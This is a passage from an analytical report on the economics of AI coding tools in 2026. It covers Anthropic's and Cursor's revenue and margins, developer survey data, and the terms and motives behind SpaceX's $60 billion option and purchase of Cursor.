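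The total then climbed very fast. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites an announcement of a $30 billion run-rate in the spring, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported $47 billion at the end of May. AI Tool Briefing attributed most of this growth to Claude Code and put its share at 50% to 60%, without naming a source. If the share was 50% in late May, Claude Code grew from $2.5 billion to about $23.5 billion in three months. That is possible, since Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled in the same period, but the claim needs better evidence.

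Claude Code's revenue also excludes part of what Anthropic earned from coding, because Cursor and other coding tools pay to use Claude. Semafor described Cursor as one of Anthropic's biggest customers. Amplifying, which keeps an index of coding tools, repeats a report that Cursor at one point supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, but that share is hard to reconcile with the two companies' revenue figures. Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Cursor's run-rate rose from about $100 million to $500 million over roughly the same months, so its own revenue was probably under $150 million. To supply even 40% of Anthropic's revenue, Cursor would have had to spend more than three times that amount on Claude.

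### What Anthropic's accounts added

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that auditors have checked the annual accounts but not the 2026 quarters. These 2026 figures are in billions of dollars and come mostly from Sacra's *Anthropic*. The first-quarter computing figure is the nine-month total minus the two later quarters.

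| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

The spring run-rates are consistent with these accounts. Revenue from April to June, multiplied by four, comes to $46.2 billion, close to the $47 billion that Anthropic gave in late May. Anthropic also beat its forecasts for that quarter, which were $10.9 billion of revenue and a $559 million operating profit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

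Most of the money came from businesses. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* put the business share at about 80% before the prospectus came out. The prospectus has two figures that come near it:

- Customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the year to September supplied 74% of revenue. There were about 11,900 of them, against roughly 40 million smaller customers.
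- Charges based on usage supplied 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the other 21%.

Neither is an exact measure of business revenue, because a small company can spend less than $100,000 a year and a large one can pay for subscriptions. But the true share is very likely near three-quarters or four-fifths. The mix in SpaceX's AI segment is nearly the reverse, with advertising on X still the largest source of revenue in 2025.

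None of these figures isolates coding, and the best evidence is indirect. Rijo found in the prospectus that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. AI Tool Briefing reports that large customers spend $500 to $2,000 a month on Claude for each engineer. If that's roughly right, a programmer brings Anthropic at least six times as much revenue as an office worker using the same product. The gap makes sense, since an agent working through a large body of code processes far more text than someone asking for help with a memo.

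### Whether Anthropic made money

Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 involved no cash leaving the company. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar contracts, which entitle investors to shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed became worth more, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

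The operating results in the table are a better guide. They went from a large loss to a profit and then to a small loss. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic mainly blamed the third-quarter loss on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity on long contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) had predicted a profit for that quarter in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so their forecast was closer to the performance of the underlying business than the reported loss suggests.

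Gross margin is harder to estimate, because Anthropic's computing costs include training new models as well as serving customers. As a rough lower limit, if all of the computing had gone to serving customers and there had been no other direct costs, the gross margin would have been 28% in the first quarter, 52% in the second and 42% in the third. Any computing used for training raises the true margin above these figures, and any other direct cost, such as customer support, lowers it.

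Earlier estimates were lower. Before the accounts came out, PitchBook (2026) put the second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* gives 40% for 2025 and minus 94% for 2024, when serving customers cost nearly twice what they paid. The exact margin is uncertain, but it has fairly clearly risen. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculated that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025, a fifth of what it earned per dollar in the second quarter of 2026.

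Over 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays a marketplace $100 for Claude and the marketplace keeps $20. Anthropic can record $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, or $80 of revenue. The profit is the same either way. Futurum Group described Anthropic as using the first method and warned that this makes Anthropic look bigger next to competitors that use the second. Strauss and O'Reilly add that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each cloud company.

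All of this helps the case for coding, but it leaves a large uncertainty about profit. Anthropic's accounts cover everything it sells, so they can't show that coding was more profitable than the rest. A customer who runs an agent all day brings in a lot of revenue but also uses a lot of computing.

### Cursor's revenue

Cursor's run-rate grew from $100 million in January 2025 to $500 million in June, $1 billion in November and $2 billion in February 2026, according to AgentScout's *Cursor Business Model Deep Dive*. Cursor was therefore about level with Claude Code in November and behind it in February. The Information reported a run-rate of $2.7 billion in the spring, shortly after SpaceX announced the option. Amplifying, citing Forbes, put it at about $4 billion by June.

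The $2.6 billion of annualised revenue that Cursor was reporting in the same month as the $4 billion covers only sales to businesses. In *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, Franco calls it "B2B revenue", so it leaves out individual developers who pay for their own plans. If both figures are right, businesses made up 65% of the total. Sacra separately estimates that large corporate buyers account for about 60% of Cursor's revenue, and small companies could easily supply the other five points.

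The split between businesses and individuals is the simpler explanation, but the $2.6 billion may also have been an older total, since it is close to The Information's $2.7 billion. The growth needed to reach $4 billion by June is plausible. Cursor had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between November and February, and a second doubling by June would have been slightly slower.

### How run-rates mislead

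Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of $9 billion, about twice its 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion. Cursor's 2025 revenue can only be estimated. If its run-rate grew steadily between the milestones above and reached Sacra's $1.2 billion by the end of December, Cursor took in roughly $600 million that year, half its year-end run-rate.

A run-rate is also accurate only if customers keep spending as they did in the month chosen. That was fairly safe to assume when software companies followed the traditional practice of annualising subscriptions that customers had already signed for. But much of Anthropic's revenue has no long-term commitment behind it, as Franzen notes, and Cursor's business plans also charge partly for usage. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the interviewer describes companies whose bills went "from like zero to $10 million" because of what individual developers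 were doing. A finance department that receives such a bill may well limit spending the next month, which would make a run-rate based on the earlier month too high.

Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Increased usage more than made up for this, but quarterly growth still slowed from 144% to 47%. Nobody could have predicted that slowdown from the spring run-rate.

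Adding the two companies' run-rates would count some money twice. If a developer pays Cursor $20 and Cursor pays Anthropic $15 of it for Claude, the two companies report a total of $35 in revenue from the developer's $20.

### Buying models from competitors

Cursor charges users a subscription and pays model companies for the computing those users consume. AgentScout lists a $20 monthly Pro plan that includes $20 of credits for AI models. If Cursor values the credits at what it pays its suppliers, a subscriber who uses them all leaves nothing for hosting, support or staff, so Cursor depends on other subscribers using less than they paid for.

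Coding agents make this harder because they can use up the credits quickly. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic charged $4 for every million tokens that its Opus 5.5 model read and $20 for every million it wrote, according to Sacra. A long task in which the agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $10 at full price, and two such tasks would exhaust the month's credits. Discounts for text the model has already read can lower the bill considerably, but a developer who uses an agent every day will still have a large bill.

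Newcomer, citing people familiar with Cursor's figures, reported that the worst losses came from a group of individual developers whose very heavy use of their subscriptions ran up Cursor's bills from Anthropic. Business plans had much better margins because they charged for usage as well as for each seat, so a company paid more when its programmers used more.

Anthropic could afford to subsidise its subscribers more heavily than Cursor could. The Decoder, relaying Forbes, reported that a $200 Claude Code plan might consume up to $5,000 of computing in a month, though that is the maximum for the heaviest users and far above the average. To match the offer, Cursor would have had to buy the same computing from Anthropic at a price that included Anthropic's profit. Cursor reportedly subsidised its users too, but much less aggressively.

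Anthropic began leasing computing capacity from SpaceX in May 2026. At the full fee, the rent is $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to 38% of Anthropic's computing costs from July to September. As Semafor pointed out, SpaceX could therefore earn some money from business coding even when customers chose Claude.

### Cursor's gross margin

Published estimates of Cursor's gross margin range from about minus 20% to slightly positive, and Sacra has published both the low and the high figure. In June it estimated roughly minus 20%, while its company profile says Cursor had reached a slight gross profit by April. The likely sources of the two figures make them easier to reconcile.

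The Information reported the earliest precise figure for Cursor's gross margin, minus 23% for the quarter ending in January 2026, and said the margin had "only recently turned positive". Sacra's minus 20% looks like a rounding of this or a similar figure. If so, it describes the winter and was out of date by June. On revenue of perhaps $300 million for the January quarter, a margin of minus 23% would mean a loss of about $70 million before Cursor had paid for any research or sales staff.

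The claim that business accounts were profitable and individual ones weren't comes from an April TechCrunch report by Marina Temkin and Julie Bort, which devtake summarised. Forbes reported the same division, and Newcomer reported a weaker version. These outlets relied at least partly on unnamed sources, some of whom may be the same people. Cursor was also trying to raise $2 billion in April, so anyone close to the company had a reason to spread good news about its margins. This is less of a concern for the minus 23% figure, because publishing it would not have helped Cursor raise money.

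Even the positive figures may make Cursor look better than it is. The Information used it as an example in a column about startups that record part of the cost of running AI models as marketing. The practice has some logic, since free trials are a form of promotion. It doesn't change the company's total loss, but it raises gross margin, the number investors look at most closely.

The reports are at least arithmetically consistent. If businesses supply 60% of revenue and individual accounts have an assumed margin of minus 30%, Cursor loses $12 on individuals for every $100 of total revenue. Business accounts then need a 20% margin to cover that loss. That would be a poor margin for an ordinary software company, but it is believable for a reseller of other companies' models.

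### What Composer changed

Most accounts credit the improvement to Composer. *The Self-Trained Model Race in AI Coding Tools* (2026), probably written two days before Anysphere granted SpaceX the option, attributes the positive business margins primarily to Composer replacing models that Cursor had been buying. Sacra also mentions routing easy requests to less expensive models.

Cursor built Composer 2.5, the coding model it released in May 2026, from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so other companies can run and modify the models. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further for coding and, according to Amplifying, says that over 85% of Composer 2.5 is its own work. Starting from an existing model let a team of about 20 researchers skip much of the most expensive stage of training. It also meant that Cursor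 paid for computing but no longer paid another company's profit on each answer. According to Synopticon Research, running Composer 2 through the hosting company Fireworks cost a fraction of what Cursor paid Anthropic for Claude.

How much could this matter? Take $100 of subscription revenue and start from The Information's minus 23%, which implies $123 of direct costs. The example below rests on three assumptions:

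- Outside model companies receive $115 of the $123, and hosting, payments and support take the other $8.
- Composer does the same work for 30% of what an outside model costs.
- Customers pay the same and use Cursor just as much whichever model they get.

| | Only bought-in models | Half of the work on Composer | All of it on Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees to model companies | $115.00 | $57.50 | $0 |
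| Computing for Composer | $0 | $17.25 | $34.50 |
| Hosting, payments, support | $8.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Total direct cost | $123.00 | $82.75 | $42.50 |
| Gross margin | −23% | 17% | 58% |

On these numbers, Cursor breaks even once Composer handles about 29% of the work, so a fairly modest shift to Composer could explain why the margin turned positive in the spring. The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of Composer relative to an outside model. If Composer cost 60% as much, moving all of the work to it would give a margin of only 23%.

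The last column also shows the case that SpaceX's purchase was supposed to make possible, with Composer running on SpaceX's own chips. SpaceX was renting out similar capacity to Anthropic at a very good price, and it can't rent out computing time that goes to Cursor's users. Running Composer therefore still costs SpaceX at least the rent it gives up, if it could have found a tenant. Cheap computing for Cursor would partly be a transfer from one SpaceX business to another.

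Cursor had reasons to build its own model rather than wait for its suppliers to become cheaper, even though *The Self-Trained Model Race* estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling about tenfold a year. Programmers tend to want the newest models, which stay expensive, and agents use more tokens as they take on longer tasks. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, yet the company's revenue kept growing. Waiting would also have left Cursor dependent on companies that could withdraw their models, as OpenAI later said it would.

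### What Anthropic's success meant for Cursor

Anthropic's results are good evidence that businesses would spend heavily on AI for coding, but much weaker evidence that Cursor's kind of revenue was profitable, because Anthropic's margin came partly out of Cursor's. When a programmer used Claude through Cursor, Anthropic earned whatever it charged above its own costs. Cursor kept what was left of the programmer's subscription fee after paying Anthropic, and sometimes the fee didn't cover that bill.

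The comparison with Anthropic was more apt for SpaceX, which owned both a family of models and the chips to run them. SpaceX could hope to keep the money Cursor had been paying to other companies if enough programmers accepted Composer or Grok in place of Claude. Many would have to switch, because the money kept would also have to cover the cost of training, which gross margin excludes. At a run-rate of $4 billion, every $40 million a year that SpaceX spends on training offsets one percentage point of Cursor's gross margin.

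SpaceX's AI segment spent $2.38 billion on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, or about $9.5 billion a year at that pace. Even at the 58% margin in the most favourable column above, Cursor's $4 billion would cover $2.3 billion of that. Covering all of it at that margin would take about $16.5 billion of coding revenue a year. Anthropic took in slightly more than that from all its products between July and September.

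## Which coding tools and models developers chose

Few businesses paid for Grok in April 2026, and some of the people who built it preferred Claude for programming. This supports the claim that SpaceX needed help with coding, although programmers had used one Grok model very heavily a few months earlier. Cursor had customers to bring to SpaceX, but it was becoming less popular with developers when it granted SpaceX the option, and its customers could switch to other tools fairly easily.

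### Grok before the deal

In March, about six weeks before the option, Musk admitted that xAI was behind in coding but predicted that it would "catch up and exceed our competitors" by the middle of the year, The Information reported. The two product leaders xAI hired from Cursor that month, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, were part of the effort to catch up. Musk is known for optimistic deadlines, so his prediction is poor evidence that xAI could have caught up by itself.

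Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that xAI had spent months trying to persuade businesses to write code with Grok. It said some SpaceX engineers had been slow to use Grok because other tools worked better, and some xAI staff used Claude instead. The article relied on unnamed sources, but its account is consistent with Musk's admission. The Decoder also placed xAI behind Codex and Claude Code that April, in both coding performance and tools. The staff's choices are more telling than a test score would be, because they had real work to finish and good reasons to want Grok to succeed.

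In a snapshot from late 2025, *AI Model Rankings* (2025), from the routing service OpenRouter, put xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 first for programming, with 533 billion tokens, or 29.9% of the total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second with 177 billion. But xAI's traffic had collapsed by April.

Token counts also overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that tokens from premium companies cost 10 to 30 times more than others. Programmers in that snapshot used a third as many tokens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as on Grok Code Fast 1, but if Claude's tokens cost ten times as much as Grok's, they spent over three times as much on Claude.

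Much of OpenRouter's traffic went instead to Chinese models, which processed 61% of its tokens in February, driven by programming and agents, according to *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026). Total traffic had grown about elevenfold in the year to mid-April, according to Codesota, so a shrinking market can't explain xAI's decline. Developers can switch models easily on OpenRouter, and many of Grok's users probably left when they found something cheaper or better. Large companies often buy directly from model makers or through a cloud provider, so OpenRouter's figures are weak evidence of which models they use.

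### What businesses paid for

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes an index of how many American businesses pay each AI company. The index uses payment records, which are more reliable than what people recall in surveys. But it leaves out free use, and Ramp acknowledges that its customers are more interested in technology than the typical business.

xAI barely registered. Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* found that 1.5% of businesses paid for it in July 2025, up from 0.6% the month before. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), which covered more than 50,000 businesses, still had xAI near the bottom of its chart in March. Meanwhile, the share paying Anthropic had risen from 16.7% to 30.6% since the start of the year, and OpenAI's had slipped from 36.8% to 35.2%.

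Ramp (2025) gives a higher figure for xAI, 8% of companies already buying generative AI in November 2025. This figure comes from Ramp's procurement and renewal records, not its index. Only 2% of new buyers that month chose xAI.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business adoption in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). Ramp then changed its method, which raised both companies' figures. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) put Anthropic at 41% in May, up 2.5 points, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1. Subtracting those changes gives April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI by the new method, so Anthropic may not have taken the lead until May. Either way, it was gaining customers quickly at the time of SpaceX's Cursor deal.

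These figures count companies that pay for any of an AI company's products, including chat. The closest Ramp comes to isolating software firms is its information sector. There, 63% of businesses paid Anthropic in March and 54% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*

Surveys of buyers agree about Grok's weakness more than they agree about who was ahead:

- Enterprise Technology Research surveyed about 500 organisations. In March 2026, 56% were using OpenAI's models and planned to continue, against 48% for Claude. SaaStr (2026), which reported the results, called Grok "a rounding error" in its headline.
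- Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications in the summer of 2025. It put Anthropic first with 32% and OpenAI second with 25%, according to TechBriefly (2025). Google, Meta and DeepSeek had another 30% between them, which left 13% for everyone else, xAI included.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its result warrants caution, especially since Ramp's payment records had OpenAI ahead until the following spring. But the two sources measure different things. Ramp counts a company once, whether it buys a huge amount of computing from Anthropic to build its own AI product or only a few chat subscriptions. So Menlo could be right about its group even though OpenAI had more business customers overall.

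*The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports that Grok was the most disliked model in the State of AI 2026 developer survey, and that many respondents objected to it on moral and political grounds. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) warned that Musk's outspoken politics had become a factor in companies' buying decisions. A better model wouldn't remove these objections, and the purchase could extend them to Cursor.

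### Cursor against Claude Code and Codex

JetBrains and Stack Overflow surveyed developers about coding tools in 2026. JetBrains, which makes programming software and sells AI tools that compete with Cursor, ran two surveys and weighted both samples to resemble the world's developers. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) covers the first, of more than 10,000 professional developers in January. JetBrains found most of them through social media ads that didn't mention AI. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers the second, of more than 15,000 developers between May and July. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April and published the results in *Agents on a leash* (2026).

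| Survey | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, January | 18% | 29% | 3% | 18% |
| Stack Overflow, late April | 51% | 61% | 20% | 20% |
| JetBrains, May–July | 39% | 21% | 16% | 12% |

Stack Overflow's figures are higher partly because it asked about any use in the previous six months, while JetBrains asked what developers were using at work. It makes more sense to compare the tools within each row, and to compare JetBrains' January results with its summer ones.

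Cursor lost a third of its share between the two JetBrains surveys. Claude Code's share more than doubled, and Codex's grew about fivefold. Cursor's use fell most in China, from 28% to 16%, but this could explain the whole global decline only if China had half of the world's developers.

The summer survey began after SpaceX announced the option, so some developers may have left Cursor because of the deal, but Cursor's trouble started earlier. JetBrains had found in January that its growth was slowing. In Stack Overflow's six-month window, which fell almost entirely before the announcement, Claude Code had two and a half times as many users as Cursor. Bratton writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies moved to Claude Code en masse at the end of 2025 and in the first months of 2026, often at the expense of Copilot and Cursor.

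Developers also preferred Claude Code to Cursor. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, surveyed nearly 1,000 of them in January and February. According to COR Summit (2026), 46% named Claude Code as the tool they loved most and 19% named Cursor. COR Summit also reported that 75% of engineers at small startups used Claude Code and 42% used Cursor. Those shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% used both.

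Companies' own records contain some good news for Cursor. Okta, whose software handles employees' sign-ins, studied more than 20,000 organisations up to June 2026. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor had added more new business accounts than any established software company during the shift to coding agents. Ramp (2026) reports that 95% of companies buying from its "AI Coding Tools" category bought Cursor. A figure this high is hard to reconcile with the surveys unless the category excludes Claude Code, which companies buy from Anthropic, so it very likely does. Among large companies, Cursor's share of the category fell from 95% in November 2025 to 92% in April, then rose to 96% in August.

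Cursor's revenue doubled while its share of developers fell. Every user counts equally in the surveys, but one engineer who runs agents all day can bring in as much revenue as dozens of people on the basic plan. Business accounts also made up most of Cursor's revenue. Cursor could therefore lose many individual developers, including unprofitable ones, and still grow. For SpaceX, losing individual developers was better than losing companies, but developers often have a say in which tools their employers buy, so the surveys may have been an early warning that companies would leave too.

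Those employers hadn't settled on their tools either. *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools* (Orosz, 2026) reported in February that almost every tech company seemed to be changing its developer tools. Many paid for several at once. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on Claude Code and Cursor, according to VentureBeat (2026). A company in that position might drop one of the two just to save money.

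### Whether SpaceX had to buy its way in

IDC argued that SpaceX couldn't build Cursor's position itself, because that position took years of product work and nobody could replicate it by releasing a better model. Grok's record partly supports this, since xAI had invested heavily in models without winning over many engineering teams.

JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code rose from about 3% in the spring of 2025 to 18% in January 2026. Codex's share grew by nearly as much in about half a year. Anthropic and OpenAI made these gains without buying Cursor, which suggests that a company with a strong enough model and a good agent could win coding customers within months.

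xAI had a harder task than either of them. Anthropic already had a strong reputation among programmers, and OpenAI could promote Codex to ChatGPT's enormous number of users. xAI had few business customers and a model that many developers disliked. So buying Cursor was probably the faster route, and speed mattered in a market where the leading tool had changed within a year. The surveys don't show that it was the only route.

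### How much model choice mattered

Cursor offered a choice of models, which suited the way businesses were buying AI. Okta found that most of its business customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026, and Ramp found that the heaviest spenders on AI did the same. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argued that applications benefit from sending each task to the model that does it best. The firm had been about to invest in Cursor, so it had an interest in the argument. But Codex's rapid rise shows why a buyer might not want to depend on one supplier.

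The main counterevidence is Claude Code, which grew much faster than Cursor even though Anthropic built it around its own models. Many developers apparently cared more about how well an agent worked than about having a choice of models. Other products also offered that choice. JetBrains' programming tools include both Claude's agent and Codex, and can connect to dozens of other agents. Developers could also pay for two separate tools, as many at small startups must have done.

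Being able to choose between models was probably a useful extra for most Cursor users and essential for some. It may have mattered more for keeping customers than for attracting them. Someone who used Cursor mainly to work with Claude could move to Claude Code and keep the same model, so whether they stayed with Cursor depended on its editor and on Claude remaining available there.

### Will businesses keep paying?

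Most engineering managers think AI has made their teams more productive. In Jellyfish's *State of Engineering Management Report* (2026), a survey of 636 engineering leaders, 64% put the gain in speed and productivity at 25% or more. Jellyfish's data from more than 1,000 companies also shows 1.8 times the throughput of pull requests (proposed code changes) at the top adopters of AI, though those companies may have been faster to begin with. More code isn't necessarily worth more money, and one respondent doubted that engineers' throughput had a direct, measurable effect on business results. The respondents' top challenge was the cost of AI tools. One said team leads were panicking over the Claude Code bill by the end of January, after which developers had only a tool that limited their use.

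A 25% gain could still justify the bill. Uber's engineers were each using $500 to $2,000 of AI a month. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month, spending $2,000 on AI adds about 13% to that cost, so the company would break even if the extra work were worth a little over half as much as the engineer's other work. Businesses therefore seem more likely to economise than to stop paying. Kharazian reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that some are already steering staff away from the most advanced models, whose share of tokens in Ramp's data had fallen to 45% from a peak of 53% in August. That could hurt Anthropic more than Cursor, whose Composer model is a cheaper alternative to Claude.

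## What SpaceX's filings say about purpose and timing

In explaining its interest in Cursor to investors, SpaceX emphasised data for training Grok, steady use of its chips and access to programmers. It didn't list revenue from Cursor's customers as a reason. Its prospectus shows that SpaceX did not pay the $10 billion in April and would owe it only if it gave up on the purchase. The IPO probably explains why SpaceX took an option instead of buying Cursor immediately. The filings don't show why the two companies signed in April.

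### SpaceX's stated reasons

In its announcement on 21 April, SpaceX wrote that it and Cursor were working on "the world's best coding and knowledge work AI", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX plans to buy Cursor for $60 billion*. Knowledge work includes office work from legal research to financial analysis, so SpaceX was presenting code as part of a wider business market. SpaceX also mentioned Cursor's distribution to software engineers, but in such a short post it did not explain why this was worth $60 billion.

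SpaceX explained more in the prospectus. In the summary of the 3 June version, SpaceX called Cursor "a compelling extension" of its plan to own computing, models and applications together. It gave these reasons:

- Cursor collects data on what programmers ask for, how they revise the results and how they design their software. SpaceX expected this data to improve Grok.
- Programmers use AI often and for important work, which creates steady demand for computing.
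- Cursor could put SpaceX's models in front of programmers, inside a product they already used.
- SpaceX's chips could make Cursor faster and better for its users.

SpaceX described coding data as "verifiable", which strengthens the point about data. A computer can run a program and check whether it passes its tests, but it can't easily check whether a chatbot gave good job interview advice. AI companies improve their models by rewarding correct answers many thousands of times, and this works best when a machine can check them. A company with a weak coding model could therefore want Cursor's data even if Cursor never made a profit. But SpaceX expected to get that data from the partnership alone.

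The summary's two paragraphs on Cursor include no figures for its revenue, growth or margins. The idea that SpaceX wanted Cursor because business coding paid well therefore comes from commentators and from Anthropic's results. The omission may not mean much, because SpaceX didn't own Cursor yet and could have been liable for mistakes in any figures it published about Cursor.

Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX described its plans for selling AI to businesses and governments without mentioning Cursor. It intended to rely on Grok's business subscriptions, a specialised sales force and engineers who would work inside customers' companies. It also planned to persuade more Grok users to pay, and suggested that it might put advertising in Grok's own app. These plans suggest that SpaceX was adding business coding to consumer chat rather than replacing chat with coding.

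### The $26.5 trillion market

SpaceX estimated that its AI business could address a market worth $26.5 trillion a year. It divided this into four parts:

- enterprise applications, $22.7 trillion
- AI infrastructure, $2.4 trillion
- consumer subscriptions, $760 billion
- digital advertising, $600 billion

SpaceX took the enterprise figure, which makes up 86% of the total, from a Digital Cooperation Organization forecast for the entire digital economy in 2026, not from an estimate of what businesses spend on AI. The forecast includes cloud services, internet connections, digital devices, robotics and other activity that relies on digital technology. Some of this overlaps with markets that SpaceX counted separately, such as Starlink's. The consumer figure is also generous, because it assumes a paid subscription for everyone aged ten or over in the countries SpaceX included.

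Cursor's run-rate of about $4 billion in June was less than 0.02% of the enterprise figure, so adding Cursor could hardly make the market look bigger. SpaceX didn't use Cursor that way. Its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) already gave the same $26.5 trillion and $22.7 trillion figures when SpaceX sent it to the regulator on 30 March, 20 days before Cursor granted the option.

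Cursor could still make the claim more believable to investors who doubted that SpaceX could win any of the market it was describing. Enterprise applications were by far the largest part of that market, and Grok had few business customers.

### The terms of the deal

SpaceX and Cursor made a computing agreement and an option agreement in April. As SpaceX set them out in the prospectus, they worked as follows:

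1. SpaceX provides Cursor with capacity on its clusters of AI chips.
2. The companies work together to improve existing models, including Grok, and may develop new ones.
3. SpaceX can buy Cursor for $60 billion but doesn't have to. If it buys after the IPO, it pays in its own shares.
4. If SpaceX decides to end the option agreement, it owes Cursor $10 billion. It owes the same if Cursor ends the agreement because SpaceX has seriously broken its terms and failed to put things right.
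5. SpaceX pays this $10 billion in cash, or in shares if it hasn't completed its IPO by then.

Of the $10 billion, $8.5 billion was a "deferred services fee" in the computing agreement, and the other $1.5 billion was a charge for ending the option agreement. Garfinkle (2026), like many reporters, called the full amount a termination fee, while The Next Web described it as being for the companies' joint work. Although most of the money was formally a payment for services, all of it worked as an exit fee, because Cursor would get it only if the purchase fell through.

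Neither fee was due at signing, and neither would be due if SpaceX bought Cursor, so accounts that have SpaceX paying the $10 billion at once don't fit these terms. Cursor got access to chips in April, but it would receive none of the $10 billion while the deal was still on. This weakens two arguments made that month. PitchBook called the $10 billion "free funding", and Auld suspected that Cursor would spend most of it on SpaceX's computing.

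It is less clear what would have happened if a regulator had blocked the purchase. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) reported that SpaceX would owe $10 billion if the deal didn't go through, a broader condition than the two cases in the prospectus summary. ABI Research's *SpaceX Signs US$60 Billion Merger Agreement with Cursor* reported that the June merger agreement also included a $10 billion breakup fee. If so, SpaceX still risked having to pay after it used the option, until the purchase closed in August.

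Reports also differ on the timetable. In May, Bloomberg Law cited unnamed people who said SpaceX expected to go ahead 30 days after its shares began trading, which would have meant July. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Pounces on $60 Billion Cursor Takeover Days After IPO* (2026) described the 30 days as the time SpaceX had to decide. The later version fits what happened, since SpaceX signed the merger agreement after only two days of trading and, according to Benzinga, had exercised the option before signing.

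### What an option could add before the IPO

The last premise in the case that SpaceX's move into coding was well timed was that the coming IPO was a reason to act at once. Whatever the deal did for the IPO, it couldn't improve the results that investors saw. A buyer adds another company's revenue to its own accounts only once it takes control, and an option doesn't give it control. The latest results in the prospectus also ended on 31 March, before the option existed. SpaceX could include xAI's past results because Musk had controlled both companies, but he had never controlled Cursor.

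So before the listing, Cursor could change only what investors expected from SpaceX's AI business. Comparing the March draft with the June prospectus gives some idea of how much SpaceX's pitch changed.

| | Draft, 30 March | Prospectus, 3 June |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated AI market | $26.5 trillion | $26.5 trillion |
| Where SpaceX claimed "frontier-level" results for Grok | Reasoning, mathematics, coding, general knowledge and more | Scientific reasoning |
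| First aims for AI growth | Earn more from the AI platform; win more businesses and governments | Earn more from consumer AI; earn more from X; win more businesses and governments |
| Cursor | No passage in the summary | Two paragraphs in the summary |

SpaceX clearly didn't rebuild its pitch around Cursor. It was already promising to win business customers in March, and the draft described Macrohard, a planned system of AI agents that would handle office work "from coding and product development to management". If anything, the June version put more emphasis on consumers. SpaceX also added a warning that the AI segment's business strategy was "still developing", an odd addition if the aim was to impress investors, though lawyers often insist on such warnings.

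SpaceX's changing claims about Grok are better evidence for the IPO reading. The March draft listed coding among the areas where Grok matched the best models, though Musk admitted that same month that it was behind in coding. By June, the claim in the summary covered only scientific reasoning and cited a named test. The regulator's staff may have asked SpaceX to support the broader claim, as they often do when reviewing a draft. Whatever the reason for dropping the coding claim, the Cursor partnership helped to fill the gap it left.

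However, SpaceX could have filled that gap for much less. A partnership with Cursor would have given it something to tell investors without a $10 billion exit fee, about 13% of the $74.4 billion SpaceX expected to net from the IPO. The fee doesn't rule out an IPO motive, because investors find a large commitment more convincing than a press release, but it does suggest that SpaceX seriously wanted the right to own Cursor.

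### Why SpaceX didn't buy Cursor before listing

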